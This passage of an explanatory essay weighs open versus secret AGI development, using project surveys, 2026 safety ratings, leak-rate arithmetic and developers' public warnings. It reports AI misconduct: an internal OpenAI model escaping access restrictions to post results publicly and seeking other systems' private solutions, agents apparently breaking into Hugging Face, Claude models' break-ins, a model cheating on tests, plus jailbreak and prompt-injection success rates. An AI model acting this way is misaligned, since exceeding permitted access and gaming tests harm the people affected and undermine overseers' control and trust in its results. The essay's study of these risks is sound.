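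Her last condition is almost the same as Goertzel's claim that complex systems leak. He concluded that secrecy is hardly worth defending, while Bergal suggested investing heavily in information security. They could agree about how often secrets leak today and still disagree about whether money and effort would reduce the leaks. A company can at least try to protect a model's weights by restricting who can copy the file, even if it can't stop former employees from remembering how they made it.

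The scale of spending in 2026 is evidence against Bergal's second condition. Anthropic would probably not have committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing if a clever individual could match its models with better software. But the expense protects the public only from people who have to train a model from scratch. CSET notes that adapting a published model takes far less computing than the original training. A wealthy developer that pays to train an AGI and then publishes the weights removes the main obstacle for everyone else. Nick Bostrom has also argued that open development could make the race between projects closer, because they would all have the same code.

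### AGI projects in 2017 and 2020

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, tried twice to count AGI projects and classify their attitudes to openness and safety. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) identified 45 projects, most of which published code. The *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) searched more widely and found 72 projects in 37 countries.

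For the second survey, the researchers searched journals, conference proceedings and websites, and added Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They counted a project as active if it had shown any public sign of activity in the previous three years. They left out work on deep learning, the technique behind today's language models, unless the project said it was trying to build AGI. They also rechecked 2017 and found that the first survey had missed about 25 projects.

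| Set of projects | Total | Code public | Code on request | No code found | Share with public code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found in the 2017 survey | 45 | 25 | 3 | 17 | 56% |
| Active in 2017, as known in 2020 | 70 | 32 | 3 | 35 | 46% |
| Active in 2020 | 72 | 33 | 5 | 34 | 46% |

The corrected figures for 2017 show almost no change in how secretive AGI projects were between the surveys. The original figures suggested that secrecy had increased because the first survey missed projects that were mostly small private companies, which tend not to publish their code. A project qualified as "public" if it had published any code related to its AGI work, which is a generous standard.

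Baum found in 2017 that corporate projects were more likely than academic ones to be active on safety, even though academic projects published their code much more often. In 2020, 11 of the 15 projects based at least partly in universities published code, compared with 14 of the 39 in private companies. The safety finding is surprising if one expects profit to make projects careless or openness to make them careful.

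By 2020, however, corporate and academic projects differed little in their attention to safety. Fitzgerald and colleagues found that 19 of the 42 purely corporate projects (45%) at least acknowledged safety issues, compared with 5 of the 13 purely academic ones (38%). If one more academic project had done so, the academic share would have been slightly higher. Three of the four purely non-profit projects also engaged with safety, including OpenCog.

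Of the 72 projects, 18 had dedicated safety work, 12 acknowledged the issue without working on it and 4 dismissed it. The researchers found no clear position for the other 38. They took this as strongly suggestive of widespread neglect, though a project's staff may be concerned about safety without saying so publicly. A hobbyist with no realistic prospect of building AGI may also have had little reason to discuss its dangers. Thirty of the projects had about five full-time staff or fewer, and the largest were more than 100 times the size of the smallest. Because these counts give every project equal weight, they are weak evidence of how carefully the projects most likely to build AGI were working, even in 2020.

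### Open and closed developers in 2026

The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index covers fewer developers in much more detail. The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators for nine companies up to 3 June. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged their grades. An overall score of 4.0 is an A, and 2.0 is a C.

| Developer | Frontier weights | Published safety framework | Overall score |
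|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Private | Yes | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Private | Yes | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Private | Yes | 2.01 |
| Meta | Private | Yes | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | Public | No | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Private | No | 0.87 |
| xAI | Private | Yes | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | Public | No | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Public | No | 0.33 |

The three developers in the index that publish their frontier weights have an average score of 0.56, compared with 1.63 for the six that don't. None of the three has published a safety framework, while five of the other six have. The open-weight companies have clearly done less to document their precautions, although keeping weights closed does not make a developer careful, since xAI does so and received a failing grade.

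It is harder to say that openness is the reason for the difference. The best-scoring companies are rich American ones with large safety teams, while two of the three open-weight companies are Chinese and the third, Mistral, is French. Meta published a safety framework while it was still giving away Llama models, so a company can do both. Part of the difference also comes from the index's design, since one indicator measures whether a company prevents users from removing its safeguards, which is very difficult once the weights are public. Another indicator gives open-weight companies some credit because people who run a model on their own computers can keep their data private.

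Open models do better on some of the other tests the institute collected. On AIR-Bench, which measures how often a model refuses requests that break laws or company policies, Z.ai's GLM 5.1 scored 0.94, just above OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 0.93. Mistral's model scored 0.40. Open-weight developers can evidently train a model to refuse. But such a test measures the model as released, and a malicious user would remove the refusals first.

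Government testers reported a larger gap in 2025. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests after a common jailbreak (a way of getting past a model's refusals), compared with 8% for the American reference models. The test mainly compared DeepSeek with American companies, and one of the American models in the wider evaluation, OpenAI's gpt-oss, also had open weights. All these models are now more than a year old.

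More recently, the AI safety startup Gray Swan launched a public tracker on 1 December 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that open-weight models were generally easier to manipulate. On prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, testers given 15 attempts compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and an open model from the chipmaker Nvidia 94.3% of the time. Closed models also did badly on some tests. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated to improve its score in 62.8% of cases, compared with 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Gray Swan says it funds these evaluations independently, but its co-founder Zico Kolter chairs the OpenAI committee that can stop a release.

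The danger from open models also depends on how far they trail closed ones. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in late 2024 that the best open models had been 5 to 22 months behind, depending on the benchmark. A year later, it put the average lag at about three months. Developers still differed widely in 2026. When the Future of Life Institute chose its companies in April, DeepSeek had no model among the ten most capable, though it released V4 soon afterwards.

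The lag between closed and open models gives people time to prepare. The institute describes how Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, sometimes for less than $50 a run. Software makers would have only as long as the lag, whether three months or 22, to repair the flaws before anyone could use an open model to look for them without supervision. Restricting a closed model's hacking abilities is much less useful once an open model catches up.

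Meta, once the best-known American advocate of open weights, has become more selective. In 2024, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that open models were inherently safer because more people could examine them and no single company would hold all the power. In July 2025, he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it opened, as the Future of Life Institute noted in an earlier collection of evidence. Meta has kept the weights of its later Muse Spark model private. Zuckerberg mentioned risk, but a company that spends heavily on a model also has a commercial reason not to give it to competitors.

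Several other developers, including OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, now publish weaker models and keep their best ones private. In 2012, Goertzel and Pitt asked whether there was a meaningful middle course between open and closed development, and this may be one. Outside researchers can study the published models, and the developer has time to learn how a more capable model behaves before deciding whether to publish it. The compromise becomes riskier as models improve, because a developer's second-best model may soon be more dangerous than the one it withheld a year earlier.

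## Secret development

A company that wants customers can't keep its existence secret, and it has to tell them what its products can do. But it doesn't have to tell them what its next model can do, how it trained the last one, or how often either model misbehaved in testing.

A small project can go unnoticed even if nobody is trying to hide it. The second survey by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute found about 25 AGI projects that the first had missed. If a group like that could build AGI cheaply, others might not know until it had finished, which is close to the "basement AI" that Karnofsky feared in 2011. Frontier systems currently cost so much that a small group is unlikely to do this. The recent debate is mostly about whether well-known companies might have a model that nobody outside has heard of.

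### Why a developer might hide an AGI

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, gave reasons to expect secrecy in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, a 2025 post for the AI Futures Project. He guessed that a frontier capability typically exists for about three to nine months before the public hears of it. He expected the leaders of a project that reached AGI to stay quiet for longer while they used the system to automate their research and build more powerful successors. He thought they would fear a public backlash, rivals racing harder to catch up, and a government that might slow them or shut them down. Kokotajlo compared them to the leaders of the Manhattan Project, who hid it from Congress partly because they thought Congress might cut off its funding.

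*AI Behind Closed Doors*, by Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), gives some support to his guess. It studies internal deployment, which it defines as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 six months before the public did. OpenAI finished Voice Engine, a speech system, in late 2022 and made it public in early 2024. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out, the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT.

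These are only a few cases, and the public knows about them because someone chose to talk about them. The delays are also counted up to release, and a company can announce a model long before releasing it. A long delay doesn't show bad intentions either. OpenAI spent part of the Voice Engine delay on safety research, and Stix and colleagues call its caution commendable.

Stix and colleagues think the economic reasons for holding models back will grow. AI researchers are among the scarcest and most expensive workers a developer employs. If a model could do their job, a company might gain more by running millions of copies on its own research than by selling access. Selling access would also let competitors use the model for their own research. The company would then have a reason to sell an older model and say little about the new one.

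Fear of theft is another reason for secrecy, since a thief who copied a model that can do AI research could catch up quickly. It is harder to predict what governments would do. A company might hide its progress from its own government to avoid nationalisation, or the government might find out and insist on secrecy for military reasons. Kokotajlo expected the White House to be told about the project, even if the project's leaders had bad motives. A president who learned of the project from a whistleblower might stop it, but one who already supported it would regard the whistleblower as a traitor.

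The newest argument that a company could build AGI secretly is that AI systems could replace most of the people who might reveal the project. A company can easily isolate a model, read all its messages and erase its memory, which it can't do to its engineers. It might keep a few senior scientists to direct thousands of AI workers and move everyone else to ordinary products. This would allow a secret "intelligence explosion", a period of perhaps months in which AI systems doing AI research push capabilities far beyond the human level. The plan requires AI systems that can replace research staff, and Anthropic judged in September 2026 that Claude Opus 5.5 was far from able to do so.

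### Why a secret might not last

The most visible obstacle to secret development is the computing it requires. Satellites can photograph data centres under construction, and the largest sites are much larger than a football field. This makes a frontier project's existence very hard to hide, but the photographs reveal little about what the project has built. A data centre used to answer customers' questions looks much like one used to run research agents, and most of the construction would be over before an intelligence explosion began. An outsider could in principle subtract the computing needed for a company's public products from its total and ask what the rest was for, but that requires knowing how much computing each answer takes, which the company can keep secret.

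Secrecy also makes it harder to raise money, because investors like to see products and growing numbers of users, and a secret model has neither. But a company can show them the revenue from weaker models, or quietly sell limited access to a few firms that will pay a great deal for it, such as traders. Rough guesses at the cost of an intelligence explosion centre on $10 billion to $100 billion. Private companies have paid for projects of that size before, including the Gorgon gas project in Australia at about $54 billion, and Anthropic raised $81.3 billion from its listing alone. A listed company has to publish its accounts, but Anthropic's prospectus disclosed how much it had committed to spend on computing, not what its unreleased models could do.

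If an AGI had to learn from millions of conversations with the public, its developer could hardly conceal it, as Kokotajlo acknowledged. Competition also weakens the motive for secrecy. If a slightly worse model can do most of the same work at a lower price, a hidden model gives its owner only a small advantage, and a company that stops releasing its best work loses customers to competitors that still release theirs.

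Foreign spies would probably find out too. That would defeat secrecy aimed at a rival country, but the public at home might still not know. The Soviet Union, for example, learned about the Manhattan Project while it was still being kept secret from Congress.

### How long can insiders stay silent?

Goertzel expected staff to carry the design of any complex AGI with them when they changed jobs. Suppose each person who knows a secret has a chance *p* of leaking it in a year, independently of the others. The chance that *N* people all stay silent for *t* years is then (1 − *p*)^(*Nt*). If *p* is 1%, a team of 50 has a 78% chance of keeping the secret for six months, but a team of 1,000 has almost no chance of keeping it for a year.

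The 1% is invented, and the answer depends heavily on it. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, estimated the rate from three real scandals. One was PRISM, the American internet surveillance programme that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. Grimes assumed that all 30,000 employees of the National Security Agency knew about it, that the secret lasted six years, and that by then the chance of exposure had reached at least one half. These assumptions gave a rate of about 4 leaks per million people a year. His highest estimate, from a scandal over unsound forensic science at the FBI involving 500 staff and six years of silence, was 245 per million, or about 0.02%.

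| People who know | Length of secret | Silent at 1% a year | Silent at Grimes's highest rate | Silent at Grimes's lowest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6 months | 78% | 99.4% | 99.99% |
| 200 | 9 months | 22% | 96% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 1 year | 0.004% | 78% | 99.6% |
| 5,300 (about Anthropic's whole staff) | 1 year | almost 0% | 27% | 98% |

The figures in the table use the formula above. Grimes's own formula caps expected exposures at one a year, so even a million people who were all certain to talk would have a 37% chance of keeping a secret for a year. This hardly affects his results at low leak rates, but it makes the formula a poor guide to a company where many people are likely to talk.

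At Grimes's lowest leak rate, a frontier developer could probably keep an AGI secret for a year even if every employee knew about it. That is hard to believe, and Grimes intended the rate as a lower bound. He assumed that everyone at the NSA knew about PRISM, because a larger number of conspirators gives a lower rate per person. If only 300 people had known, the rate would have been 100 times higher, and a thousand people would have a 66% chance of keeping a secret for a year. However, he could study only secrets that came out, and including the best-kept ones would lower the rate.

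The assumption that people leak independently is at least as doubtful. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, which uses the same model, treats leaking as "memoryless", so a person is as likely to talk in the first week as in the fifth year. Real employees react to events and to each other. A frightening test result could alarm a whole team at once, and a generous share scheme could keep a whole company quiet. Suppose a company's staff are equally likely to be loyal, each with a 0.01% chance of leaking per year, or resentful, each with a 1.99% chance. The average is still 1%, but the chance that a thousand people all stay silent for a year rises from 0.004% to 45%, because a loyal staff would probably all keep quiet.

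The philosopher Charles Pigden's concept of "defectibility", discussed in *Suspicious conspiracy theories*, helps to explain why no single leak rate applies to all secrets. A conspiracy is defectible if its members lose little by exposing it and gain a lot. An engineer gains a lot by taking a training method to a better-paid job, but one who reveals that a model deceived its testers may lose a career and a fortune in unsold shares, while most of the benefit goes to other people. On this account, training methods should leak faster than safety records.

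People also have to believe the leak. If an employee announced that an intelligence explosion had started, many readers would take it for the usual hype unless the employee could produce documents or logs. If each person has a 1% chance of leaking in a given year, and only one leak in ten is convincing, a project with a thousand people has a 37% chance of going a year without a convincing leak.

### What outsiders knew in 2026

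The events of 2026 can't show whether anyone is running a completely unknown project, since a successfully hidden one would leave no evidence. They provide more evidence about the other three secrets. The table gives the dates for the best-documented cases.

| Event in 2026 | Known inside | Known outside |
|---|---|---|
| Failures of OpenAI's long-running internal model | Several weeks or more before 20 July | 20 July |
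| Break-in at Hugging Face, 11–13 July | 20 July (that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible) | 16 July (that a break-in had happened) |
| Breakthrough by Buckmaster and Alpöge | 15 August | About 1 September, as a rumour at OpenAI |
| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof | 5 September | 8 September |
| Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude | 15 November at the latest | 20 November |

Companies quickly revealed capabilities that made them look good. On 10 August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) announced that an unreleased research version of Claude had made progress on a problem related to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The model had proved that at least 67.2% of certain numbers behave as the hypothesis predicts, up from 41.6%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest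 problem* pointed out that the hypothesis itself was no closer to a solution.

OpenAI followed on 8 September with *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). A new internal model had solved a question about the equations of fluid motion that had been open for about 90 years. OpenAI had heard rumours on 1 September that two of the Millennium Prize Problems had been solved, so it set the model to work on the remaining ones and had the proof four days later. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the effort used roughly 10,000 agents and cost millions of dollars.

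OpenAI described this model as "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", which it began releasing on 3 September. Astra's first customers therefore got a model that OpenAI had already surpassed, and learned this five days later. The more capable model was still unreleased on 7 October, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026).

Gaps of a few days are much shorter than the three to nine months that Kokotajlo guessed. But they are measured from when a model did something impressive, and it may have been able to do so for some time before anybody asked it to. They also concern achievements that a company would want to advertise. A developer would have less reason to announce in the same week that its model had shown a new ability to design weapons or to speed up the developer's research tenfold.

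Some employees also want to publicise results. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on his website on 20 November that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, according to Mint's *Claude solved a 150-year-old maths mystery, claims Anthropic researcher*. He had messaged Amodei about publicising the proof the Sunday before. The announcement came the day after the company's listing, and Alpöge called the timing "horrible" but wrote that he could not live with waiting any longer. Anthropic declined to comment. At least four mathematicians checked the computer-readable version of the proof within a day or so. A proof of this kind is about as hard to keep secret as a result can be, since whoever announces it may become famous and anyone with the right software can confirm it.

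OpenAI kept its methods hidden for longer. In October, it published 722 mathematics manuscripts from the same unreleased model, which had attempted roughly 4,000 problems. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the release included summaries of the model's reasoning and estimates of the computing it used. But OpenAI withheld the prompts and the computing time for each problem, even though its own advisory group had asked for such details, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland said people should treat claims that a single agent solved a problem in one attempt as "unverified" until others can use the model and repeat the results. Secrecy about methods can therefore leave outsiders unsure about capabilities, because they can check that a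 proof is right without knowing how much help the model needed to find it.

One method did leak, through an AI system. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model, able to work on its own for very long periods, that found a better way to train small language models during a test. OpenAI had told it to report its results only on an internal channel, but it got past the restrictions on outside access and posted them in a public code repository. OpenAI closed the post quickly, but other participants in a public contest had already seen it and built on the idea. One of them was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing. This is a single case with a fairly minor secret, but it is evidence against the idea that AI workers would be unusually good at keeping secrets, and even a developer that monitors them closely can discover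 a leak too late.

The same post is the best evidence on how long a safety record stays private. OpenAI announced in May that the long-running model had disproved a well-known conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but it did not publish the model's failures until 20 July, roughly two months later. The post also describes the model trying to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it had been set. OpenAI had paused internal use because of such incidents, built new tests and monitoring, and restored limited access several weeks before it told the public. It seems to have responded sensibly in the meantime, so slow disclosure does not by itself show that a project is careless.

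On 25 September, Altman admitted that OpenAI had "not been as fast as we would have liked" in disclosing incidents, and said it was putting the most severe first. Boston 25 News' *OpenAI halts release of new artificial intelligence model amid safety concerns* (2026) reports that many of the known incidents involved internal models that OpenAI never planned to release. Outsiders would not normally have been able to test these models.

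Developers can also learn of an incident after others do. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, published in August, dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't discover that its own agents had probably carried it out until 20 July, so it wasn't keeping their role secret before then. Anthropic took about seven months to notice one of the break-ins by its Claude models.

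### Whether secrecy is unsafe

Kokotajlo objected to secrecy mainly because so few people would be checking the system. He expected a few dozen people to be responsible for checking whether it could be trusted, and a similarly small group of executives and officials to decide which concerns to take seriously. Some alignment failures lead a system to stop people from noticing and fixing them. Once a system is more capable than its developers and has wide access to their computers, one such failure could cause a catastrophe. He thought the most likely result of a secret project was a misaligned superhuman AI that the people in charge believed to be aligned.

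More reviewers would help, by the same arithmetic as for leaks. If each reviewer has an independent 1% chance of spotting a hidden flaw, 30 reviewers have a 26% chance of finding it, and 300 have a 95% chance. The chances probably aren't independent here either, because reviewers trained in the same methods tend to miss the same things. Outsiders with different training would therefore be useful, but a secret project would find it difficult to let them in.

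Stix and colleagues add that a model may have weaker safeguards inside a company than outside it. Researchers often work with versions that never refuse a request, and safeguards that slow a model down are inconvenient for staff. A company also has less commercial reason to fix a fault that no customer will see. An internal model may also have access to the code, the computing and the training of its successors, which no customer's copy would have. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that much of this is speculative because so little is public. OpenAI's failures in 2026 support part of their argument, because they happened during internal use and its existing tests had not caught them. But limited internal use also allowed OpenAI to stop the model before many people depended on it. If someone is looking for a new model's faults, keeping it inside the company for a while protects the public from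 them.

Secrecy would be dangerous even if the AGI did exactly what its owners wanted. Kokotajlo feared that the few people in control could use it to take over the government. He also warned that leaders who had taken reckless risks might be tempted to ask the AGI how to avoid being tried for them.

He used to believe that announcing progress towards AGI would make rivals race harder, and that a careless one might then win. By 2025, he thought rivals would race about as hard as they could anyway, and that the Chinese government would learn the important facts through spying. He favoured a compromise in which the public knows what the latest systems can do and at least ten thousand outside researchers can study them, but the weights stay secure. He was not very confident in this view.

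His argument about spies, however, applies mainly to governments. American companies probably know less about each other than Stalin knew about the Manhattan Project, so publishing internal results could still show a competitor which research to copy and help that competitor raise money. Kokotajlo's compromise would work better if every company had to follow it, since no developer would then be giving its rivals information without getting any in return.

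The Navier–Stokes episode also suggests that rivals speed up when they hear of each other's progress. Alpöge had been working on a related problem for almost a year with Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and they had a breakthrough on 15 August. Willison (2026) describes how word of it reached OpenAI before the pair had published. Within days, OpenAI had thousands of agents working on the subject. It evidently had capacity to spare, which counts against the claim that everyone is already racing as fast as they can, although a few million dollars is very little to OpenAI. But the episode also weakens the case for secrecy, because Buckmaster and Alpöge had announced nothing, and a rumour was still enough to start a race that the public knew nothing about until it was over.

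## Public statements and private concern

Developers can also conceal what they believe. If a leader privately expects a disaster but reassures the public, hiding that belief may matter more than hiding a training method. Leaders who warn of a disaster they don't believe in are misleading people too, although the warning could still be right.

Leaders' beliefs alone don't show whether their companies neglect safety. A worried leader may still race for the reasons given in the competition argument, and a leader who isn't worried may take precautions because customers or courts demand them. But leaders' beliefs do affect how outsiders should interpret everything else a company does, including its requests for regulation and its promises to stop.

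### Four combinations of belief and speech

| | Warns the public | Says little |
|---|---|---|
| Worried | Wants help, regulation or an agreed slowdown | Fears ridicule, lawsuits or a public outcry |
| Unworried | Wants recruits, customers or influence over the rules | Sees nothing to warn about |

Ridicule was a strong reason to keep quiet about the risks of AGI when most people thought of it as science fiction, but legal exposure is now a stronger one. In a lawsuit like the one advocacy groups have brought against Anthropic and other developers, a lawyer could use an executive's public warning as evidence of what the company knew. Leaders may also keep quiet to avoid alarming their staff or giving a government a reason to step in.

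Companies also have ordinary motives for talking about safety. Researchers who care about safety prefer to work for a company that seems to share their concern. Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argues that AI companies are scared that their employees will come to see them as "the bad guys", because the companies would then struggle to hire and keep talent.

A warning can also work as advertising, since a system that might wreck civilisation must be very capable. In January 2026, Amodei published a 38-page essay on the "real danger" of civilisation-level damage from superhuman AI. He showed it to Axios in advance (*Behind the Curtain*, 2026). Quartz described the essay as partly a "positioning statement" for his company.

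David Sacks, formerly in charge of AI policy at the White House, has made the best-known accusation about regulation. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), which takes his side, quotes him as accusing Anthropic in October 2025 of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, in this case by making them so expensive that startups can't compete. Sacks accepted that losing control of a superintelligence was a legitimate worry, but said Anthropic was exaggerating it far beyond the evidence.

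Someone with a motive for giving a warning may still believe it. A person who sells flood defences may profit from a flood warning and still move their own family uphill. But the motive makes the warning weaker evidence of concern, because an unworried person with the same motive might have said the same thing.

### How much a warning proves

Economists call a statement cheap talk if anyone could make it without giving anything up. A costly signal is an act that only someone with the professed belief would find worthwhile. The following example uses illustrative numbers to show the difference.

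Suppose 100 of 200 company leaders are worried, and 60 of the worried leaders and 40 of the unworried ones give public warnings. An outsider who knows only these numbers should put the chance that a given leader is worried at 50%. If that leader gives a public warning, the estimate should rise to 60%, because 60 of the 100 leaders who warn are worried.

Now suppose that 20 of the worried leaders would order a costly pause in development, but only 2 of the unworried ones would. Of the 22 who pause, 20 are worried, so a pause should raise the estimate from 50% to 91%. In general, if the outsider starts with a probability *p*, and a share *a* of worried leaders and *b* of unworried ones would do something, then seeing it done changes the probability to

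*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

| What the outsider sees | Share of worried leaders | Share of unworried leaders | Chance that the leader is worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| A warning | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| No warning | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| A costly pause | 20% | 2% | 91% |
| No costly pause | 80% | 98% | 45% |
| A pause that investors reward | 20% | 10% | 67% |

A failure to pause is weak evidence that a leader isn't worried, since most worried leaders in the example don't pause either. They may think a rival would overtake them. Ten speeches by one executive with one set of motives are also hardly more informative than a single speech, whereas ten independent warnings would raise the estimate to 98%.

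The last row of the table may apply to Anthropic's delay of its next model. The company's shares rose by 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise may have had other causes, and Amodei couldn't have been sure how investors would respond. The delay is still evidence of what he believes, because the strength of a signal depends on what the sender expected to lose. But if companies learn that investors reward caution, later pauses will reveal less about what their leaders believe, though the public would still benefit from them.

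### From keeping quiet to speaking out

In July 2011, a German LessWrong user with a background in psychology proposed in *Self-improving AGI* that people building AGI should eventually stop talking about its dangers. The author thought such talk was harmless at the time because outsiders didn't take it seriously, but that it might provoke fear and even violence in a decade or so, when robots were common. The author therefore favoured a "semi-covert" international project, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, that would tell people it was building a roughly human-level AI without mentioning that the system could improve itself.

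The argument rested on the author's prediction that most people would never consent to a self-improving AGI, however patiently anyone explained it. As evidence, the author pointed out how many Americans still rejected evolution. On this view, if developers were going to build the system anyway, informing everyone could only create opponents. But people might also refuse because they understood the risk and didn't want to take it, and that would be a reason to reconsider the project.

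One reader objected that fewer people would check a secret system, a point Kokotajlo later made too. Separate secret teams would also be less likely to warn each other about designs that seemed safe but weren't. The same reader warned that a project caught lying about its aims would lose the public's trust, and that the essay had already made its author a liability to any project that wanted to seem open. Another reader thought enough persuasion could change public opinion, so a vote against AGI needn't be final. The author agreed about the drawbacks of secrecy and added that a leak would cause an "absolutely fatal" backlash.

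The proposal wasn't popular even on LessWrong, where its score stayed just above zero, and it isn't evidence that any developer followed such a plan. Tallinn had found in the same year that most AI researchers had never thought about the problem, which would mean that most of the developers who stayed silent weren't worried.

A few future leaders of the industry warned publicly about AI early on. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, called AI his "number 1 risk for this century" in a 2011 interview on LessWrong. Altman wrote in 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In May 2023, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

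By 2026, the warnings were more specific and included requests. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that the signatories included senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic.

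One of them was OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In *An Alien Mind*, published in September, Pachocki (2026) described a night in mid-2023 when early results convinced him that he would see machines much smarter than people in his lifetime. He and a colleague spent that night "wondering how to alert people to the significance of this". OpenAI released its first reasoning model, which came from that research, more than a year later. Pachocki seems to have been worried for some time about results that the public hadn't seen, although OpenAI's leaders were already warning about superintelligence in general terms in 2023.

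He also wrote in his essay that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Marketing doesn't easily explain this admission, since calling a product dangerously powerful may attract some customers, but saying that nobody can fully monitor it is less likely to.

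Six days later, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, he warned that AI agents working together might seize "the entire internet" within a year, possibly within six months. In a second essay, on 30 November, he still thought it "infeasible and undesirable" to stop AI development altogether but wanted the industry to slow down. WPXI also reports METR's estimate, published a few weeks before the second essay, that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. By that estimate, Amodei's own company was speeding up while he asked the industry to slow down. He might have been worried but under pressure to keep up with competitors, or he might only have wanted to sound responsible.

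Pachocki made the most concrete proposal in an essay on 22 November. He wanted developers to agree not to cross certain limits until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to reach a specified milestone. bdnews24's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) quotes Altman calling the essay "the most important thing OpenAI has published in awhile".

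The limits would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Perplexity is *e*^*L*, where *L* is the model's average prediction error, or loss. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, or perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.5. A perplexity of 2.5 is equivalent to the uncertainty of a choice among 2.5 equally likely options. Pachocki expects new capabilities to appear when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, a perplexity of about 2, but he doesn't know what they will be.

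Perplexity would be hard to turn into a rule. Developers use different data, so their figures aren't comparable, and later training can make a model more capable without changing the perplexity measured earlier. Pachocki therefore wants to combine it with other measures. He didn't propose a particular limit or starting date, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, so other companies have so far been able to endorse the idea without accepting a specific restriction.

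Publishing the losses may have put OpenAI at a disadvantage. Shaya Zarkesh, a former Anthropic researcher, considers such figures among the industry's most closely guarded information. Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, calls their release "a true olive branch", because OpenAI had no assurance that its competitors would do the same. He also notes that OpenAI may expect a limit based on perplexity to suit it better than its rivals. If so, OpenAI published the losses partly out of self-interest, and a company that wasn't worried might have done the same.

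A company can be outspoken about future dangers and still reluctant to discuss its own record. After Anthropic disclosed its models' break-ins, the American congressman Greg Casar sent Amodei a list of questions. In a second letter, Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had withheld the logs and had not fully answered most of the questions. One unanswered question was how often a model used inside the company had acted outside its authorised container in the past year. Anthropic may have left it unanswered partly because the answer would attract legal as well as public scrutiny.

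### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI law that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Private lobbying is a useful check on public statements, because a company that doesn't expect the public to read its proposal has less reason to write it to win public approval.

The draft would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of a major disaster. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the threshold as more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would need to persuade a federal court. Wiblin adds that the court's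 order would lapse after 45 days unless the department proved its case again.

The draft would also override state laws that require developers to disclose safety information, undergo outside evaluation or report incidents. In their place, it would require evaluators to register with the Commerce Department and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

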